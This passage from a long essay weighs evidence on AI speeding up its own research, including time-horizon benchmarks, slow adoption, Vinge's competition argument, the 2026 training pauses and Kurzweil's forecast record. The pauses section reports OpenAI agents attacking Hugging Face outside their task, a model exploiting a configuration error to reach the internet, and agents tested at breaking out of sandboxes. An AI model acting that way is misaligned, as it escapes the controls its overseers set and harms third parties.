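Even an accurate figure for the share of projects Claude leads would not measure the speed of research. If Claude leads a quarter of projects and those projects take as long as before, research speeds up only if the people who used to lead them do other useful work. The share could also rise because researchers start many small projects they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand.

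Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from the index, quoted by thezvi, has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and coming close to full automation by the end of that year. Two figures are too few to determine the shape of the curve. If the share was 1% in February, a straight line reaches 90% in late 2027, while a logistic curve reaches it in early 2027. Both projections assume that the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads, which seems unlikely.

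Later system cards estimated the acceleration itself. thezvi reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, put it at 1.5 or more. The later card for Haiku 5.5 raised this to 1.7. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra thinks it already has. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the threshold.

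These estimates rose from one month to the next, partly because each included newer models. They do not independently confirm METR's result, because both use Anthropic's index and largely the same scores.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Naam's evidence from OpenAI points to much slower progress. In the company's records up to July 2026, models completed 80% of research tasks of about 15 minutes without help, with no recent improvement. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added data from Google and newer data from OpenAI. He finds that between June and October, OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or the forecast scenario *AI 2027* implied. He believes benchmarks mislead because their designers choose tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messy.

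METR's time horizons have risen very fast. Their doubling time was seven months for 2019–2025 but only 89 days for models released since 2024, according to METR's January 2026 update. By May, the best model had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. Comparing 16 hours with OpenAI's 15 minutes suggests a 64-fold gap between benchmarks and reality.

Most of that gap comes from comparing different success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If 80% horizons had then doubled every seven months, they would have reached about an hour by July 2026, or four times OpenAI's figure. Faster doubling would widen this gap. Naam is therefore right that models do worse on real work, but the difference is much smaller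 than it appears from the famous numbers.

The two measures also differ because METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates are presumably for researchers who know their own projects. A repair that takes a newcomer an hour may take the person who wrote the code ten minutes, so the same work would count as a longer task on METR's measure than on OpenAI's.

A horizon at 80% success can also stay flat while models improve, if staff give them harder work. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, and its success rate falls by 3 percentage points each time task length doubles. A new model that scores 6 points higher at every length would have a horizon of an hour. If staff then give it harder tasks that lower its success rate by 6 points at every length, the recorded horizon returns to 15 minutes. People tend to give better tools harder jobs, so a flat line in company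 records is weaker evidence of stalled progress than a flat line on a fixed set of tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated benchmark time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid rise in earlier years may have come from models improving within this easier range.

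METR also treats its estimates of human working time as exact, a weakness that ErnestScribbler (2026) tested in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Allowing for errors in these estimates changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less reliable, and one kind of systematic error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR's figures are therefore better for tracking how fast models improve than for deciding whether a particular model can do a day's work.

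*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving quickly in public models but are getting harder to measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's findings at Anthropic and Naam's at OpenAI could both be correct. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released comparable records. The findings also concern different abilities. According to METR's interviews, the speed-up came mainly from AI that assists people, while the records Naam uses count a task as a success only if AI finished it alone. Help Net Security reported in September that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, and those tasks would be failures by Naam's measure.

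### Faster progress and self-sustaining acceleration

METR's report does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic kept adding people and chips throughout the study. AECI scores rose by about 15 points a year in one period and about 29 in another. A company that kept gaining 29 points a year would be progressing very quickly but no longer accelerating.

METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely. Research has diminishing returns and depends on compute, so doubling its pace would take a remarkable increase in some other input. AI labour could be that input, but it would have to keep growing. Cotra points out that a fixed gain in productivity cannot sustain a higher rate of progress, because the remaining ideas keep getting harder to find. In the Jones model with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, making researchers ten times as productive makes algorithms improve about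 3.2 times as fast at first. If productivity then stays at that level, the extra speed fades as the algorithms approach 3.2 times the efficiency they would have had otherwise.

Anthropic's models are still improving, and better models could supply the continued increase in labour. Whether they supply enough depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research. Suppose Cotra is right that researchers have become ten times as productive, that labour makes up half of research effort, and that the whole productivity gain came over the 29 points gained since October 2025. Research effort would then have risen about 3.2-fold, or about 4% per point, well below the roughly 15% that Cunningham and colleagues' calibration requires. These numbers are very rough, but they show how AI could double the pace of research while the feedback loop remained too weak to sustain itself.

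METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration, since it found no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. The most relevant evidence for continuing acceleration is METR's remark that some growth rates had recently risen again, though most of the data behind that remark is not public. If AECI growth rose well above 29 points a year while staff and compute kept growing at the same rate, the case for a strengthening feedback loop would be much better. METR could not yet test this reliably because it had only about a year of data since the pace changed.

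## Adoption and deliberate restraint

Even if Anthropic's research has become twice as fast, other organizations have to find uses for the better models before much changes outside the company. Finding uses for earlier technologies took decades. People can also slow AI down on purpose, although those who call the Singularity inevitable doubt that anyone could keep this up for long.

### AI as a normal technology

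*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case that AI will change society slowly. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone having to treat them as "a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor think both optimists and pessimists tend to picture AI that way.

Narayanan develops the idea in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), which divides technological change into four stages, with programming as the example. First, language models became able to write code. Second, companies turned that ability into coding agents. Third, programmers tried the agents casually, then worked out more careful ways of using them. In the fourth stage, organizations rearrange themselves around the technology. For instance, businesses might write their own software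 instead of buying it. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in programming. Faster progress in the first stage does little to shorten the fourth, which depends on how quickly people and institutions change.

Narayanan's main precedent is the electrification of factories. Before electrification, one steam engine drove every machine in a factory through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and gained little. The large gains came when they laid out factories around the assembly line, which they could do because electric power could go anywhere. Narayanan says this took 40 years and required changes in training, hiring and labour law.

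The economic historian Paul David gave similar dates in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply about half until around 1920. AI should spread faster, since it reaches offices through computers and cables they already have, but this equipment does not help a company decide which departments it still needs.

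Some delays are also easier to remove than Narayanan suggests. In a 2025 talk quoted by the publisher O'Reilly, he pointed out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of its paying users, had been using its reasoning models on a given day. Altman had released these figures in a post, where he also said that the shares had since risen to 7% and 24%. OpenAI had just launched GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning by itself, so usage rose without users learning a new skill or changing how they worked.

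### Much more code, slightly more software

According to the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If it keeps rising in a straight line, half of all firms will use AI by early 2031. If it follows a logistic curve through the same two points, half will use it by late 2029 and 90% by about 2035. Two points are too few to tell which curve is right. The survey also gives little indication of how much work AI does, because it counts a bakery that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that has automated its call centre.

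The evidence for programming is better. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. It measured coding activity by commits, the batches of changes that developers save to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

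Most of this gain was lost before release. A summary of the research from MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that developers started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) gives a 741% increase in code written and only a 20% increase in releases. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but both accounts describe a large rise in code and a much smaller rise in releases.

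Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review, test and approve the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. If both inputs carry equal weight and human effort stays fixed, multiplying AI's contribution by 2.8 raises output by only 24%, and unlimited AI would raise it by 26%.

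Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not rise. GitHub releases and app stores don't include software that companies write for their own use, where Narayanan expects much of the growth. Autonomous agents are also very new, so companies have had little time to reorganize around them. The 30% could well increase, but probably only as fast as the slowest human step allows.

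### Adoption inside the laboratory

Narayanan has become more careful about recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 talk he said its arrival would follow the usual slow pattern. In July 2026 he said his framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it", because he thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

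This position is sensible on jobs but much less helpful on the Singularity, because it sets aside the case in dispute. The journalist Derek Thompson, who greatly admires the original essay, raises the same difficulty when he asks what happens if AI that writes its own code starts a cycle of self-improvement. He also quotes Chollet's remark that AI still cannot do any 2022 job from start to finish without supervision. That is good evidence of slow change in the wider economy, but runaway progress in AI research does not require AI to replace translators.

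AI companies adopt their own products quickly. Between 2021 and 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote their code by hand. They then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and by 2025 they had agents that could write and edit whole files. Anthropic now says Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. The people who build the tool are also its first users and can change it when it does not suit them. Electrical engineers likewise kept improving generators and motors while most factories still ran on steam.

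Slow adoption elsewhere could still hold back AI research by limiting revenue, since AI companies pay for chips partly with what customers spend. The bottlenecks that Demirer and colleagues found may also exist inside AI companies. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024, but METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. These figures measure different things, but it would be surprising if review and judgement were bottlenecks everywhere except in AI research. Slow adoption is therefore a strong argument against a sudden economic transformation, but a fairly weak one against faster research.

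### Vinge's competition argument

Vinge did not think slow institutions would matter in the end. He argued that progress towards the Singularity would continue even if every government feared it, because advances in automation bring such large economic or military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other, but each would most like to race alone and least like to slow down alone. Racing lets a company win the market if its rival slows down and avoid losing it if its rival races. Both companies therefore race, and they end up with an outcome that both consider worse than mutual restraint.

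This conclusion assumes that the advantage is large and that neither company can make its restraint conditional on the other's behaviour. If each can see what the other is doing and resume at once when the other cheats, slowing down together can be stable. The conclusion also depends on what the companies think they will win, because a company that expects to lose control of the machine it builds has much less reason to be first.

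### Technologies people held back

Human reproductive cloning is the usual example of successful restraint. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in 1996. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it. Thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Biological difficulty alone probably doesn't explain this, because Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

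Vinge could fairly reply that bans on human cloning were much easier to keep because cloning offered no advantage worth competing for. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and the monkey team implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy births. In humans, each failure could mean a miscarriage or a sick child. Infertile couples had better options, and no army or company would have gained anything from a cloned baby.

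In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar norm when he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment, so regulators had little chance of noticing in time. Other scientists condemned him and did not rush to copy him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Restraint can survive one violation if the violator gains nothing by it, but a single violation that produced a self-improving machine might be enough to end it.

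Military technology fits Vinge's argument better. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later, the US government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman feared falling behind the Soviet Union and approved the bomb against their advice in January 1950. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955.

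Restraint on biological weapons has had mixed results. The United States gave them up in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and more than a hundred countries have since joined a treaty that bans them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The two countries kept to the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere much better. Each could detect the other's explosions from far away, and both could continue testing underground.

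Advanced AI offers the kind of advantage that made the hydrogen bomb hard to resist. Training the largest models takes huge data centres and chips from very few suppliers, and inspectors could plausibly count both the data centres and the chips. They would struggle more to detect a better algorithm, or a company using its existing chips for forbidden research. An agreement on computing power therefore seems more like the test ban, while an agreement on how companies do their research could fail for the same reason as the treaty on biological weapons.

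### Readings of history

These precedents do not show that a technology will always be adopted or that people can always stop it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that claims of inevitability rest on beliefs about history that technical expertise cannot settle. It divides people who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, which treats the change as certain, and a weak camp, which treats it as likely. Vinge belongs to the strong camp. In 1983 he was already sure of the outcome, though he thought nobody could predict the technical process that would lead to it. He added the argument from competition ten years later.

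Fisher and Severini also cite the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the growth of coal extraction to derive a "Law of Acceleration" and later extended it to thought itself. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They find a similar belief in Kurzweil, who calls the Singularity humanity's destiny, and in Altman, who in 2021 called the coming progress unstoppable. In their view, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, treats "technology" as a single force with a fate of its own.

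They apply the same scrutiny to sceptics such as Modis, whose S-curves also assume that history follows one pattern. He once fitted a curve that showed internet use levelling off at about 72%, but it has reached about 92% in the United States.

Fisher and Severini also observe that believing superintelligence is inevitable creates pressure to build it first. If a government starts a programme for this reason, its rivals can then cite the programme as proof of inevitability. The belief may therefore help make itself true. This doesn't refute Vinge's argument from competition, which makes a claim about incentives that can be compared with what companies do when slowing down is costly.

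### The pauses of 2026

By August 2026 the leading AI companies showed signs of slowing down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same, although the White House planned to vet leading models before release and Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test them.

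*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Its title refers to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company that had nothing to do with the task OpenAI had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

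He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

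The leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which supports steps similar to Amodei's evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

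OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because one of them had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research, which had also examined OpenAI's systems, had not verified its fixes to the weaknesses they reported.

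Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if not satisfied by then. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the decision. The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that companies must keep building smarter AI.

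Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Their actions count against the simplest version of Vinge's argument, in which nobody in a race ever slows down. But Vinge's claim was about the eventual outcome, and a delay of 11 days or six weeks hardly affects that.

Amodei accepts part of Vinge's reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. But he also thinks competition can favour safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's own race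 towards superintelligence pushes its rivals to race too. He thinks the example Anthropic sets does not justify this, partly because he finds its standards far too low and partly because Amodei admits that a company can also set an example from second place.

### How much a waiting period would slow things down

Amodei's most specific new proposal is a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself.

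In Ord's terms, the rule sets a minimum generation time, which prevents an intelligence explosion in the strict sense but not very fast growth. With a 14-day wait there can be at most 26 generations of models a year, and with a 90-day wait only four. If each round already takes three months, a 90-day wait after every round would only delay the three-million-fold gain in Ord's example from 15 months to about 30. A company might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements that never count as a much more capable model.

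Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If companies applied a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all office work would arrive three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on a model that already predicts rapid self-improvement.

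By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company is continuing smaller experiments in the meantime, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it. Amodei considers the delay very substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic lost the full six weeks, it would give up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

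Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead allows. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, a fallback that still rests on Vinge's argument about competition.

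### Opponents of slowing down

Some critics doubt that Anthropic has given up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original training date or the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed in its October filing for a share sale that there would be a delay of more than a month, and it released two new models on 9 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too could not measure it.

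Others object to regulation itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying that such rules would let the biggest companies write the law and shut out newcomers. He also asks who would oversee the regulators. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen similarly accused some executives of wanting a government-approved cartel. Amodei's proposal would spare smaller companies, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains, but a newcomer would face the full cost as soon as it caught up with the leaders.

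Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. News like this makes a competitor nervous about waiting, though it does not show how fast Google is training the next models. Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone, and he wants Congress to make them compulsory. Lotz reports that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to change. For now, Anthropic alone decides whether its training run starts in January.

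## The record of forecasts and expert surveys

The case for slowing down rests largely on forecasts, such as Amodei's warning about swarms of agents. People have been predicting when machine intelligence will arrive for more than sixty years, and some of the predicted dates have passed. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but nobody did. Kurzweil's forecasts are a better test because he made more than a hundred for a single year.

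### Six grades for one forecaster

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that in early 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 102 of them entirely or "essentially" correct. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions in the same book and graded 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

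*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, gave harsher grades. In 2020, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results. The programmer Dan Luu graded a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as proof of his accuracy.

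| Grader | Year predicted | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | various | a Wikipedia list | 7% | not given |

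Much of the disagreement comes from how graders divide the text. Suppose each prediction combines three independent claims, each with a 60% chance of being right. A grader who marks the claims separately will mark about 60% of them correct, while one who requires all three to be right will mark about 22% of the predictions correct. Kurzweil's style makes this worse, and the *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that he would make fewer false predictions if he named the kind of change he expected and gave the details only as examples.

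Graders also treat near misses differently. Kurzweil counts a prediction as essentially correct if it comes true a year or a few years late, because his critics usually say he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a fair answer to someone who says a thing will never happen. It is less convincing when the date matters, and Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. He predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion operations per second by 2009, and defended the prediction by citing an IBM machine due in 2012. The fastest computer in late 2009 ran at less than a tenth of the predicted speed. On an exponential trend, a prediction that comes true three years late can be a tenfold overestimate for its original date.

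### One right, one wrong, one disputed

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would mainly use portable computers, much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of ten years before. Hardly anyone disputes that he was right about this. Laptops overtook desktops in worldwide sales in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. But the prediction is a single sentence in the book, and Kurzweil counted it as two correct predictions in his October count. IEEE Spectrum points out that the same passage also describes computers in rings and earrings, and people carrying at least a dozen networked computers on or around their bodies.

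When Fortune (2017) asked Kurzweil for a prediction that had failed, he named self-driving cars by 2009. In his book, he had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and said that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so the forecast got half credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same.

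The disputed case is Kurzweil's prediction that people who spoke different languages would commonly use translating telephones. He concedes that none were on sale in June 2009, but replies that a Spanish-English app came out that October and that he had written "commonly used" rather than ubiquitous. By the ordinary meaning of "commonly", the prediction failed in 2009. In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's results thought such apps had become good enough for ordinary conversation only in the previous few years. He also thought Kurzweil had overestimated progress in hardware and biology but done much better on software, the more relevant field for AI.

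A percentage of correct predictions is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, but Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's bold ones. Armstrong considered even 30% far better than chance for forecasts as specific as Kurzweil's, though nobody has a good way to calculate the score expected by chance. Many of the predictions depend on the same trend in computing, so they succeed or fail together.

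Forecasts whose dates keep changing are easier to judge. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 he had moved this to 2029. In Ynet's *By 2032, we will defeat aging*, from 2026, he puts it at around 2032. The date slipped by 18 years in the first 15 years and by only three in the next ten, so he may be getting closer. He also based the original forecast on too high a figure. He wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the increase was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

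Forecasts of computing power can be checked without a panel of judges. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, and that the world had "kept on schedule for the Singularity". His figure implies a doubling about every 1.4 years, but the formula he published in 2001 implied roughly 18 doublings over that period, or well over a 200,000-fold improvement.

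### 2029 and 2030

Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the first date, and the second is four years away. Current models beat most people at many tasks, but papers written by AI agents failed to satisfy NeurIPS authors in 2026, which shows that these agents do not yet exceed good researchers at research. Vinge gave no probability for his forecast, so even if it fails, people could still dispute how wrong he was. He made a firmer claim in the same essay, that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, but if someone builds a superhuman machine in 2028 with methods already known in 2023, his supporters could still say he was right.

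Kurzweil's date of 2029 has clearer terms because he bet on it. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who doubts that a computer will pass the test by then. Three judges each question the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and do well when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

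No computer has yet passed the test in Kurzweil's bet, though models have passed easier versions. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 played a human persona in five-minute conversations, and judges took it for the human 73% of the time. The bet requires a much harder test, in which an expert spends two hours trying to expose the machine. In October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AI an 85% chance of passing in time, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Kurzweil therefore has a good chance of winning a bet that many experts thought absurd in 2002. A win would not settle whether an intelligence explosion follows, since a machine can imitate a person for two hours without being able to improve itself.

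### Sceptics who were too slow

Allen and Greaves ended their 2011 article by predicting that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near, which can't be checked until then. Their narrower claim, which AI Impacts summarizes as a prediction that human-level AI will not arrive by 2045, can be checked much sooner. Some of their evidence for slow progress is already out of date. They noted that a chess program could not use its skill to play other games, and that a medical program could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. Six years later, AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and any current chatbot can answer the question about the tightrope walker. Both statements were true in 2011, but both limitations were overcome much sooner than the pace they described would suggest.

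Professional forecasters have made similar mistakes. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. The best model in June 2022 solved about 50%, close to their forecast for 2025.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it a 2.3% chance, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard. The same forecasters also underestimated progress on several other benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the miss.

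These failed forecasts were mostly about tasks with checkable answers, on which AI has improved fastest. They are good evidence against confident predictions that a benchmark will remain unsolved for years, but weaker evidence about how soon AI will run a company or a research programme.

Few sceptics publish dates that others can check. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did so on 1 January 2018 and promised to review his predictions every January for 32 years. Brooks (2020) is his second report. He predicts, for example, that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reposts the economist John Quiggin's 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Quiggin is mocking predicted dates that keep slipping, but a forecast that is always 20 years away cannot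 be tested.

### What surveys asked

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 of them, about 15% of those it invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results.

The survey described an argument, much like Good's, that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half of the respondents thought this argument had at least an even chance of being broadly correct, but only about three in ten called it likely. Both shares were close to those in the group's survey seven years earlier, in 2016, even though AI had improved enormously since then.

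In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. The survey defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date had moved to 2047. A 13-year shift in one year suggests that researchers had little idea of the date beforehand, and perhaps little afterwards.

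The answer also depends on the wording. AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance by 2116. That is 69 years later than the date given for every task, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks. People may think of separate mental exercises when they read "task" and of a nurse or a plumber when they read "occupation".

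Even the way a question is worded affects forecasts. Respondents who estimated the probability of an event within a fixed number of years consistently gave answers that implied later dates than those who named the year by which it had a 50% chance of happening.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date forecast, assuming that happens, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

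| Milestone | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a long, adversarial Turing test | Metaculus users, 2025 | May 2029 |
| Machines better at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AGI by a demanding definition | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines better at every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

The differences between these forecasts combine the effects of definition, group and date, except for the two questions in the 2023 survey, which differed only in wording. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Researchers who have published at a conference are not necessarily good forecasters, and those who ignored the invitation may hold different views. Surveys are therefore good for showing how widely researchers disagree, but they cannot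 show whether AI research meets diminishing returns, which most respondents have probably never tried to measure.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, revises its forecasts every few months. In the scenario, AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence within 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

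Forecasts then began to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming.

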